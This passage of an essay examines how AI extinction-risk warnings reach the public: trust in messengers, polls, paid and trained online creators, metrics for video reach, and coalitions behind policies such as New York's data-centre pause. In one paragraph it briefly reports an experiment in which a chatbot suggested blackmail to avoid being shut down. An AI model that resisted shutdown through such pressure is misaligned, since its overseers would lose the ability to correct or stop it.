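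In November a Stanford political scientist asked him whether those shares undermined his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* takes its title from his answer, in which he also agreed that the shares were "blood money". People ridiculed him online, and a few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports.

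Coxon was calling for a slowdown that would probably have made his shares worth less, so they are a reason to doubt his motives only if Seymour is right that warnings push prices up. But listeners also judge whether a speaker lives by what he says, and Coxon did badly on that test until he made the pledge.

Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon had a mixed reception for a different reason: he still worked at Anthropic. The newsletter writer Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, considered the story important because a senior insider had confirmed the claim and nobody at the company had denied it. Seymour took Hubinger's employment as a sign that Anthropic had approved the statement. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

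The post counts against Seymour's reading. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, which few advertisements would do. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they fear less responsible rivals. That is fairly close to Seymour's account of their motives.

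Employees are good witnesses to what their colleagues believe. Their testimony is weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct, and three people who have worked at the same company and heard the same arguments provide less evidence than three strangers would. Coxon also said that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. A listener who distrusts the whole industry may pay more attention to scientists outside it, such as Geoffrey Hinton or the university researcher Yoshua Bengio.

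People can also believe a warning and think worse of the person who gives it. In Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet*, a conservative columnist lists the odds of disaster given by Amodei, Hinton and Elon Musk. He writes that to the average voter, this can sound like Russian roulette in which the people loading the gun are asking for trust. Such a voter believes the warning but thinks less of Amodei.

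### Friends, scientists and chief executives

The most direct evidence on trust comes from *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a survey by the public relations firm Edelman. In October 2025, Edelman asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries how much they trusted various people to tell them the truth about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The table shows the share who chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale.

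| Trusted to tell the truth about generative AI | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My friends and family | 71% | 71% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| Someone like me | 68% | 68% | 62% | 78% | 87% |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 53% | 60% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| My chief executive (employees only) | 50% | 52% | 46% | 67% | 83% |
| Chief executives in general | 27% | 32% | 33% | 54% | 83% |
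| Government leaders | 24% | 28% | 29% | 38% | Not asked |

American employees trust their own chief executive nearly twice as much as Americans trust chief executives in general. This suggests familiarity matters a lot, and it is one reason campaigners pay online creators whom people already follow.

The high score for friends may mean only that people expect their friends to be honest. Owen's sister would not lie to him about AI, but she probably can't tell him whether anyone can control it. The 53% for scientists is also hard to interpret, because "scientists or AI researchers" covers both Bengio and Hubinger. Someone who trusts university researchers but distrusts company researchers had to give both groups a single score.

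The public doesn't always believe scientists, even when most of them agree. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* notes that about 88% of scientists in one survey considered genetically modified food safe, while the share of Americans who agreed fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. It argues that most people can't judge the evidence, so they judge the institutions behind the technology. But the scientists in that case were trying to reassure people. A scientist who warns about a technology that people already distrust may find it easier to convince them.

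AI executives have little public trust. In a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, most respondents distrusted each of nine AI leaders to handle AI responsibly, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). Amodei has warned about AI more than most, but about 75% distrusted him, compared with about 70% for Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg.

Voters of all ages seem to dislike Amodei less than Altman or Zuckerberg. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives net ratings of −33 for Amodei, −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg among 1,566 registered voters. Amodei's warnings may have helped him, or his rating may be closer to zero because fewer voters know who he is. Either way, he is a poor choice to reassure or alarm a wary audience. Warnings from him, Altman and Musk did not move conservatives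 in the Engagious focus groups.

In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), Amodei wrote that ordinary people suspect the AI industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He doubted that any publicity campaign could change this, though he thought curing cancer might.

Politicians are hardly more trusted. In the Veleonis poll, 83% of voters did not trust Congress to regulate AI responsibly, although 58% wanted more federal regulation. In May, CBS News (2026) found that most Democrats and independents had doubts about government policy, while Republicans were divided. A senator who warns about AI risk can therefore expect many listeners to want regulation but doubt that he will write good rules.

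### Testing the words without the speaker

For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that wants states to remain free to regulate AI, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. The sample was national, with extra respondents in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Respondents read five quotations, each from a different famous person, in random order and without the speakers' names, and said whether they agreed with each.

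| Author (hidden from respondents) | Message, shortened | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must develop moral judgement and design systems that show reverence for life | 60% | 8% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs a rich and powerful elite | 44% | 18% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve people's lives | 38% | 18% |
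| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | The US should cut red tape and build the most AI infrastructure | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% | 31% |

Respondents didn't see the speakers' names, so the survey can't show whether Americans listen to the pope. His sentence may have won because it is hard to object to, though The Washington Stand reports that 32% were still neutral. Toscano and Stone give these results for voters as a whole, so they don't show whether Hawley's attack on elites appealed more to Republicans or Democrats. None of the five quotations was about extinction.

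Voters agreed with a quotation from Altman by a 20-point margin when it appeared without his name. In the Veleonis poll, which named him but quoted nothing, his rating was −51. The surveys were months apart, and agreeing with a statement is different from liking the person who made it, but his name would probably have made the quotation less popular.

To measure a speaker's effect properly, researchers would need to give everyone the same warning and randomly vary only the name attached to it. Toscano and Stone ran a separate, somewhat similar experiment about election candidates. They randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, such as making companies liable for harm to children, and asked whether this would make people more likely to vote for him. Voters of both parties liked candidates from their own party who supported liability. But the experiment measured whom people would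 vote for, and a voter can support a candidate without having learned anything from him.

Brodeur and colleagues came closer to testing whether the source matters. In their paragraphs on AI's energy use, crediting a scientist instead of a news article made almost no difference. But readers didn't know or feel close to either source. The result is a reason not to assume that the right speaker will transform a message. It doesn't show whether Ruth would take extinction more seriously if she heard about it from a judge instead of a chief executive.

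### Matching the speaker to the audience

Religious leaders are obvious messengers for audiences that distrust both companies and Congress. In the NBC News survey that Blaze Media cites, Pope Leo had a net rating of +34 and AI had one of −20. In May 2026 the pope published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

In Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026), Jason Husser, who runs the Elon University Poll, said that several ideas in the pope's letter resonate with many Americans but far from all. His examples came from a North Carolina survey the month before, which found strong opposition to data centres and support for limiting AI in schools. Many people there already agreed with the pope, so their answers cannot show that he persuaded anyone.

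Even a popular messenger can look less independent when someone from an AI company appears alongside them. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the letter's launch at the Vatican, and the Institute for Family Studies' *How freaked out should Silicon Valley be by Pope Leo* (2026) joked that Leo had joined "Team Anthropic".

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller tried a more partisan approach in a talk to national conservatives in 2025. He told them that AI threatened things conservatives especially value. Mass unemployment, he argued, would threaten the dignity of work, and artificial sexual partners would threaten the sanctity of marriage. He explained afterwards that he would talk to liberals about inequality instead. He wanted to give each side its own reasons to oppose superintelligence, so that the issue would not become associated with only one side.

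Some people who shared his aim thought the talk would work against it. In an online discussion, one critic argued that Miller had presented AI as something liberals were imposing on conservatives, and that liberals who read this might start to support AI. The critic also disputed his claim that the big AI companies want people to have their most intimate relationships with AI, saying this seemed fair for one or two companies but that others train their chatbots to refuse sexual role-play. The critic suggested telling conservatives that *even liberals* were worried about chatbots and relationships, which would appeal to the same values without making an enemy of anyone.

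Miller's defenders replied that the talk could prepare conservatives to listen to people like Nate Soares. But the talk also listed rationalists among the groups hostile to religion, and much of the concern about extinction developed in the rationalist community. Anyone who looked into Soares's background might then trust him less. Neither side had figures on how the audience responded, but the dispute illustrates a practical limit on matching, since a talk written for one audience ends up online, where the others can read it.

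Parents can speak from experience and have nothing to sell. One parent surveyed by Toscano and Stone said ChatGPT had "brainwashed our teen" and convinced her to hate her family. Owen, the illustrator, would probably listen to a union official who told him what AI is doing to other illustrators' contracts. The parent and the official would be speaking about harms they know, but on superintelligence they would have no more authority than anyone else unfamiliar with the subject, unless someone had taught them the argument.

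### A Climate Outreach for AI

A communications specialist with more than ten years' experience in climate work has proposed doing that teaching through an AI version of Climate Outreach. This British charity divides the public into seven groups according to their values, studies what motivates each group and whom it trusts, and provides its findings and training for free. Its original survey had 10,385 respondents.

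Whoever ran the AI version would first ask the same seven groups about AI. They would then find out whom each group trusts, test messages on each group, and train doctors, scientists, clergy and other professionals to talk to adults who are not looking for information about AI. To save money, they would build on an existing survey of 3,513 British residents. An American version could use a similar division of the US public that researchers have already made.

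The evidence from climate communication is mainly that organisations from local councils to the UN's climate science panel use Climate Outreach's work. They evidently find it useful, and its political neutrality probably helps, but their use of it is little help in judging whether people believe a trained doctor more than an untrained campaigner. The effects predicted in the proposal are modest, with opinion shifting by between a few percentage points and a little over ten. That range comes from research on social movements, which work quite differently from a doctor talking to patients.

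Others in the field questioned whether to start with the general public, and suggested starting with policymakers and professional groups. They also wondered whether climate was a good comparison. The proposer accepted both as open questions.

The comparison is weakest on expert agreement. A doctor who talks about climate change can repeat what nearly all climate scientists believe. AI researchers have no such agreement about extinction, so a doctor who talks about AI risk would have to explain a dispute. That takes longer and leaves patients more room to side with the optimists.

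A neutral organisation would also have to decide whether its messengers should mention extinction at all. The proposer predicts that warnings about present harms will do better in most of the seven groups, as they did in the MaxDiff test. If so, an organisation that followed its own research might train hundreds of trusted people to talk about jobs and children, and leave warnings about extinction to the chief executives.

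## How does AI risk reach people who are not looking for it?

Trusted speakers can only persuade people who hear them, and many Americans don't go looking for news. *What types of news do Americans seek out* (Toff, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults mostly get news because they happen to come across it, up from 39% in 2019. The share is 73% among adults under 30 and 26% among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults under 30 usually come across news*.

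People who aren't looking for news mostly come across reactions to it rather than the details. About two-thirds of the 3,560 adults in Toff's survey said they mostly saw funny posts and opinions by accident, but only 31% said the same of in-depth information. While watching videos about ink, Owen, the illustrator, is much more likely to come across a joke about killer robots than a forty-minute explanation of why people might lose control of AI.

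Many people also try to avoid the news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that 42% of respondents across 48 markets sometimes or often avoid it, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that six in ten Americans have cut down on it. Some news reaches them anyway. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news there only when they are using the platform for other reasons. In the Reuters Institute survey, 46% of respondents got at least some news from creators, people who build a following by posting their own videos.

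### What people take in

People who see political content in their feeds may learn little from it. *Do people learn about politics on social media*, a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 442,136 participants, found no evidence of political learning in observational studies, which record what people do without changing it. The remaining studies found only small gains in knowledge.

Creators can still shift opinions. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged randomly chosen groups to follow five creators each from August to December. Some groups got progressive creators who mostly covered politics. Others got progressive creators who rarely did but had each made about ten educational videos on subjects such as climate change or public health. The comparison groups included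 people who followed entirely non-political creators or nobody new.

A recommendation alone raised viewing only modestly, so the main results come from participants who could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators. These participants watched an average of 11–15 videos per creator. Following either kind of progressive creator moved policy views to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with following non-political creators. That would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to a position further left than about 54% of it.

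The mostly apolitical creators affected policy views about as much as the political ones did while posting far fewer political videos, so each of their political videos probably had more effect. Their followers also rated them as more informative and trustworthy. This is the best evidence for asking a cook or a science teacher to talk about AI risk occasionally, though the researchers don't list AI among the subjects of the educational videos. The study paid viewers up to $180 each for their attention, which a campaign could not do, but Chmel and colleagues expect creators to have more influence on people who chose to follow them.

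Campaigners probably can't rely on recommendation systems to show more AI risk content to people who have watched some. After participants had watched the assigned creators for months, their feeds had about the same political mix as before. People who followed only non-political creators became more conservative, most likely because they spent more time on apps where right-leaning content was popular. Someone who opens TikTok to watch a warning about AI will also see whatever else is popular there.

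### Paying creators who already have an audience

Campaigners can pay someone whom people already watch to talk about AI risk, whereas they cannot arrange a resignation post like the one in September 2026, which got over 100 million views. *Unexpected Voices* (2026) uses the term "actor drift" for people getting political content from someone they followed for other reasons, such as a chef on Instagram. For example, someone might follow a watercolour teacher for years and then hear about superintelligence from her.

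ControlAI, the group that briefed British politicians, has paid for this kind of access. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode that ControlAI sponsored on the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a similar programme and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

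An audience reached through a creator also gets the creator's own opinions. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other views seriously. A fan who trusts Green on science and looks up what he believes may come away less worried than ControlAI would like. But a wary viewer may also find it easier to listen to a host who is open about his doubts than to a campaigner.

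A video's title can matter as much as its content. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views, but a viewer who remembers only the title may believe that an AI has killed someone.

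### Training new ones

Some organisations train creators instead of buying individual videos. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in the San Francisco area, took about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about novels. During the programme, 60% of their output had to be about AI's effect on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Akshyae Singh, one of its founders, grew up in India and told Transformer that people like him have had no voice in AI safety.

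One fellow, Janet Oganah, has a TikTok audience that is about 70% women. Her videos reach people who are not looking for information about AI risk and whom a lecture at Harvard would miss. She mostly discusses AI in relation to jobs, so her view counts are a poor measure of how many people have heard the extinction argument.

Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a looser programme of that name, held in Berkeley in July 2026 and partly funded by MIRI. Nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived there rent-free for a month as long as they posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day. Anyone who missed a day had to leave. The videos could be about almost anything, because the organisers thought pressure to discuss AI safety would make people sound inauthentic. They also wanted to befriend creators who might become famous and help later.

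Most of the fellows did not go viral. The programme's most-viewed video was about a woman who had texted her ex-boyfriend. Another, which passed 6 million views, corrected misinformation about how much water data centres use. It did not warn about losing control of AI, and it may have made some viewers less hostile to AI companies. Avalon Warren, a fashion creator with 1.3 million followers, came closest to what the organisers wanted with a post about a security breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

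The organisers said fellows could argue against taking extinction seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that made that argument. After a month as guests of worried hosts, fellows may come to share the worry or may prefer not to contradict their hosts, and viewers cannot tell which.

### A film and some workshops

*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, follows a father-to-be who wants to know what kind of world his child will inherit. That opening fits the finding that Americans respond well to messages about children. Apple TV's cast list includes Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who are building AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of their fiercest critics.

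*The AI Doc* took $1,271,825 in American cinemas (The Numbers, 2026). At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 people, nearly all of whom chose to see a film about AI. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, more than 50 for every ticket, so most people who came across the film by accident probably saw only the two-minute trailer. Box-office takings don't measure what cinema audiences or trailer viewers believed afterwards.

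The AI Safety Awareness Foundation runs in-person workshops for people without a technical background, and planned a nationwide workshop day in the United States for 27 April 2025. Ruth, the paralegal, could ask a workshop leader about her firm's research tool and get an answer, which an advertisement can't give her. But she would first have to sign up for an AI safety workshop. A session at her workplace or her union's monthly meeting would be a better way to reach her. One person working on the programme said that it would benefit from better data on which messages are effective.

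### Counting views, minutes and people

One of the organisers in Berkeley hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would have bought. That is a sensible target for a campaign that wants to be seen, but a view means roughly that a video started playing for someone, so someone who leaves after three seconds counts the same as someone who watches to the end.

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, who work on funding AI safety projects, tried to improve on this. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, count "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar:

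views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment ÷ cost

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. The audience score is higher for viewers with more influence or more potential to help. Fidelity measures how well the video conveys an important message, and alignment measures how close that message is to what the funder wants people to hear.

Suppose a 10-minute video costs $11,000 and gets 100,000 views, and people watch a third of it on average. That makes about 333,000 minutes of viewing, or 30 per dollar. Multiplying by an audience score of 4, which the channel Rational Animations received, gives 120, while a score of 12, which the AI safety YouTuber Robert Miles received, gives 360. A funder's opinion of the audience can therefore triple the result even if viewing time stays the same.

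Chen and Abramovitch estimate that good AI safety channels get 150–300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar, while paying YouTube to promote a video gets about 8. The YouTube figure has no quality multipliers, so the channels' advantage is smaller than it looks. Mox, an event space, cited about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to justify a three-month fellowship for twenty creators.

The underlying data were also questionable. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that his short clips should have scored 389 rather than the 18 listed in the original table. He also said that people watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, not the 33% assumed for podcasts in general, and that some podcasters had bought part of their audience through advertising. Another commenter, Percy, objected that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed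 their minds, so the method measures cost and watching time rather than effectiveness.

None of these measures shows how many people heard about AI risk for the first time. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi observes that people who watch AI safety videos on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels. In an invented example of how much this can matter, an AI safety channel and Owen's watercolour teacher each receive $20,000 to make a video about AI risk.

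| | AI safety channel | Watercolour channel |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 600,000 | 120,000 |
| Different people who watched | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Already knew the argument | 90% | 20% |
| People hearing it for the first time | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Views per dollar | 30 | 6 |
| New people per dollar | 2 | 4 |

The safety channel gets five times as many views as the watercolour teacher but reaches half as many new people. Her advantage would disappear if half of her new viewers left before she got to AI, which is quite possible because they came for advice on painting skies. A funder would have to survey viewers to fill in the third row, since platform data doesn't show what people have heard elsewhere.

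Reaching the same people again also has some value. Trazzi says he needed an interview, a long article and several videos before he fully understood one well-known AI takeover scenario. But a campaign that wants to widen its audience should count repeat viewers separately.

### What should a video ask people to do?

Trazzi would judge videos partly by what viewers do afterwards. His favourite example is a 2025 video by a little-known channel, Siliconversations, about how to email a political representative in 17 seconds using a ControlAI tool. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. He had heard from people involved that a collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations, with 1.4 million views, led to far fewer emails, which would be less than one for every 700 views.

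Trazzi credits the difference to the request, which was the whole purpose of the shorter video. The audiences may also have differed, since a small channel's regular viewers could be unusually committed. Randomly assigning viewers to see the same video with or without the request would separate the two explanations.

Others would rather send viewers somewhere they can learn more. The founder of an online AI safety course advises creators to link to a course and judge themselves by monthly clicks rather than views. He thinks people are more likely to keep donating or writing letters once they have studied the subject for 25 hours. This might work for the few viewers who could change careers, but Owen is unlikely to go from a 30-second clip to a 25-hour course. The founder also warns that creators who count clicks could replace a useful request with an easier one.

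AI in Context, a channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gets millions of views, but one critic complained that it is better at turning them into newsletter subscribers than into political pressure. The same critic thought the Berkeley programme had no political goal either. Its organisers might agree, as they wanted creators to earn an audience's trust first and perhaps ask for something later. One reason to wait is that people often dislike feeling sold to. But creators who never ask for anything will find it hard to learn whether they have affected anyone.

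In the 2024 experiment by Chmel and colleagues, months of watching changed people's opinions and their donations to causes, but not whether they voted or protested. Turnout was already very high that year, which left less room for an increase. Still, creators who want political action probably can't expect it to follow from a change of opinion. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about AI risk, told Transformer that he sees the task as "persuading people that they can make a difference", rather than convincing them that superintelligence is bad. A 17-second email to a representative is reasonable to ask of someone who had not planned to think about AI that day, although the representative may not give it much weight because it took so little effort.

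### Who paid for the video?

The technology investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to publicise AI risk "propaganda". When applications opened for the Berkeley programme, he described the people behind such work as "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Transformer points out that his own investment firm had finished an eight-week programme for content creators a couple of weeks earlier. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI.

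Polls give little support to Sacks's explanation. Americans object to AI far more over privacy, jobs and power bills than over extinction, and hostility was widespread before most of these videos were made.

Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse AI safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, so viewers have good reason to ask where the money comes from. But ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, which would stop both Anthropic and its rivals from building it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates are not trying to help AI companies, though he thinks many are too close to them and too reluctant to propose rules that would hurt them.

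When Transformer asked organisers and fellows in Berkeley about the charge that they were manufacturing a grassroots movement, most shrugged. "That does fit the technical definition," one fellow said. Another argued that artists have always needed someone's money and that audiences still decide whom they like. This is a fair defence of paying creators, but it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. Green had a better defence of his sponsored episode, because he could point to his unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

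Disclosure is harder for fellowships than for sponsored videos. A creator can name a video's sponsor at the start. Someone who lived rent-free in Berkeley in July and talks about extinction in October has no sponsor to name for that video, but followers might still want to know about the free housing. American agencies are already struggling to keep up with paid influencers in elections, according to Persuasion's *From Vibes to Votes*. Creators have a practical reason to disclose such support themselves, because followers who learn about it from Andreessen may stop trusting them about everything else.

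## Should AI safety advocates join the wider anger at AI?

An alliance with people who are angry about data centres or AI's effects on jobs and children would give AI safety advocates the supporters they lack. Transformer reports that a San Francisco protest in March 2026 against the race to build ever more powerful AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. But many of the rules these allies want would do little to prevent human extinction, and a rule that did prevent it might not address their complaints.

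### The case for a coalition

Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks extinction risk will be left out of politics unless safety advocates ally with people who have other grievances. He assumes that Congress will legislate on AI and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. Safety advocates can't outspend the industry. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Advocates therefore need allies with another kind of power, such as voters, workers and customers.

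Those people will come to a protest about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres. McCoy calls these problems "symptoms" of a few investors and executives gathering enormous power and answering to nobody. He thinks people who warn of extinction are describing the same underlying problem from another angle.

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worked in television for decades before he came to AI risk through Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time. Extinction is still his main concern, but he says advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination". He wants them to seek support from worried parents, people who live near data centres and everyone else with a complaint about AI.

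Polls support part of this argument, since few voters rank AI among their top issues and most who do seem to have reasons other than extinction. Local opponents have also stopped real data centres. But the September 2026 warnings and ControlAI's briefings both drew attention to extinction risk without an alliance with AI's other opponents. Neither has led to a binding law, so McCoy could reply that getting attention doesn't give safety advocates power.

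His diagnosis covers only part of the danger. A superintelligence whose aims nobody can check could kill everyone even if a publicly owned laboratory, answerable to an elected parliament, trained it. Allies who had joined to fight billionaires might be content with such a laboratory.

### The case against

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), by the researcher and writer Anton Leicht, argues that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. People commit to a movement's vague ideas and specific demands, he says, and often feel betrayed when the demands change. AI safety demands have to change because the technology changes. For example, a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already be campaigning for something unworkable.

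Members of such a movement would also struggle to tell whether they were succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects members to drift towards causes that are easier to grasp, such as inequality, the environment or dislike of technology companies.

Leicht also fears that a movement would damage the credibility of advocates' experts and the public support for regulation that already exists without much prompting. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht says they believed the opposition to it was genuine. If AI safety donors had organised that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have called it astroturfing, meaning a funded campaign made to look spontaneous.

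This is only one reading of the senators' motives, and some of the 99 may simply have joined the winning side. Opponents such as Marc Andreessen make similar charges whatever advocates do.

Leicht's example of a successful movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united very different people around one demand, and he says its organisers could not have moved them to another issue. One reader disagreed, arguing that the same coalition has reassembled under the same leader over migration and "control". If that is right, a movement can change its demands as long as members recognise the old grievance in the new ones. That would work better for McCoy, who offers people a grievance against unaccountable power, than for an advocate who needs them to follow a technical debate about training thresholds.

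Events since 2025 give Leicht's prediction mixed support. Bernie Sanders, a leader of the populist backlash, met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026 and was proposing a ban on superintelligence by September. So at least one populist has taken up extinction risk instead of ignoring it. It is unclear whether his supporters would still insist on that ban if someone offered them lower power bills.

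Leicht would prefer many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular stake, such as artists on copyright. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. A narrow group is less likely to drift from its cause, and its mistakes are less likely to discredit researchers elsewhere. But these groups still need money, and if AI safety donors funded all of them, a journalist would only have to read their accounts to accuse them of astroturfing.

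### Three policies

It is easier to tell whether the allies' aims conflict by looking at particular laws.

| Policy | What it offers people angry about AI | What it does about extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| A pause on new data centres in one state | Relief from higher bills, water use and noise | Little, if companies build elsewhere |
| A child safety law for chatbots | Protection for their children | Something, if a regulator can inspect AI systems; almost nothing, if companies only have to check users' ages |
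| Mandatory testing of advanced models | Little for their jobs or bills | Possibly a lot, if the tests can detect the danger and a regulator can block a model that fails |

A coalition can support all three at once, but its members may disagree when someone offers to trade one for another. Suppose AI companies offer to accept mandatory testing if Congress bars states from passing their own AI laws. An advocate who thinks AI could kill everyone within ten years has a strong reason to take the deal, but the parents in her coalition would lose their state's chatbot law. If the companies instead offered strict age checks in return for dropping the tests, the parents would be tempted. The allies can agree beforehand to refuse such offers, but the advocate then has to be willing to turn down mandatory testing.

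Data centres cause a different conflict, because local opponents and safety advocates may not want the same things. A resident worried about her power bill may be satisfied if the company pays for its own power plant, but that wouldn't make the AI trained there any safer. Someone worried about extinction might accept an enormous data centre next to a school if inspectors could see what it was training.

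A demand for safety testing can divide advocates from one another as well as from their allies. It is a promising shared demand because the Engagious focus groups supported testing whether or not they feared a catastrophe. But campaigners who want a halt could object that passing a test would make a model look safe when no existing test can show that it is. And Owen, the illustrator, could still lose the rest of his commissions to a model that passed every test.

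One sceptic of coalition protests said they would feel differently if advocates had a feasible policy that would help substantially and needed only more supporters to pass it. The sceptic thinks the policies that would help are rather radical. If so, a coalition built around modest rules might get all of them passed and still leave most of the danger in place.

### New York's pause

In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would pause permits for large data centres for a year. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) describes it as a combination of at least four earlier bills. The bill would apply to data centres needing 20 megawatts or more, charge them separate electricity and water rates, and make their operators invest in the local community. Builders would have to pay prevailing wages and use American iron and steel. The New York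 State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts more than 60 memos of support.

On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on building data centres above 50 megawatts, a narrower measure than the bill, which she had not yet signed. The Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) quotes her reasons: higher utility bills, depleted natural resources and uncertainty for New Yorkers. The order exempts data centres for manufacturing, research, education and health care, according to the Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One Year Moratorium* (2026).

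The order is not a blanket ban, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine stresses in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). It requires state officials to publish proposals by February 2027 for connecting very large users to the electricity network. Bill Conrad, a Democratic assemblyman who voted for the broader bill, thought that acting fast might be a good move but that Hochul was also trying to appease people, according to BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). The bill was still awaiting her decision in early September (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026).

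The pause supports McCoy's view that politicians respond to organised anger, because no other state had imposed one. But it is a weak way to slow AI. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* that the pause is meant to give the state time to write rules protecting the environment and the energy grid. Casper counts 132 data centres in New York, so the headline presumably refers only to the very largest, which companies can build in other states. A rule meant to prevent dangerous AI could also hardly exempt research regardless of what the researchers were building.

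New York's bill looks a little like what Leicht predicts, with each group adding its own demand until the list covers wages, steel and heat pumps. But it isn't a test of his claim that a coalition would drop extinction risk, because preventing extinction was not one of the bill's stated aims in the first place.

### Is it honest to recruit people over present harms?

Suppose an advocate who cares mainly about extinction asks Owen to join a campaign for illustrators' contracts. If she also wants illustrators to be paid fairly, she can say so without lying. But if she lets him believe that contracts are the campaign's only purpose, then spends his membership fee on lobbying for model tests, she has deceived him. A reasonable check is whether Owen would feel cheated if he learned why she recruited him.

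Sherman tells reporters that extinction is his main concern. That is better than hiding it, but a mother who comes to a meeting about chatbots has probably not read the interview. Someone would have to bring up extinction at the meeting itself, before anyone asked her for money or a signature.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends a coalition whose organisers admit they have their own agenda. The organisers would look for common ground, such as opposition to concentrated power, even where people's reasons differ. They would also go to town halls, unions and churches and talk to people as equals.

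An honest introduction could be short. A speaker might say, "We want this chatbot law for its own sake. Most of our money comes from people who are mainly afraid that AI could kill everyone, and we also lobby for tests of advanced models. We won't give up the chatbot law to get those tests." The last sentence is the hardest to live up to and probably the one a parent would care about most. A group that can't promise that should say so.

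Some people would leave after hearing this, but nobody seems to have measured how many. PauseAI got no response in an artists' Facebook group, which is a reason to expect that at least a few would lose interest. But followers who find out later are likely to be angrier than those who knew from the start.

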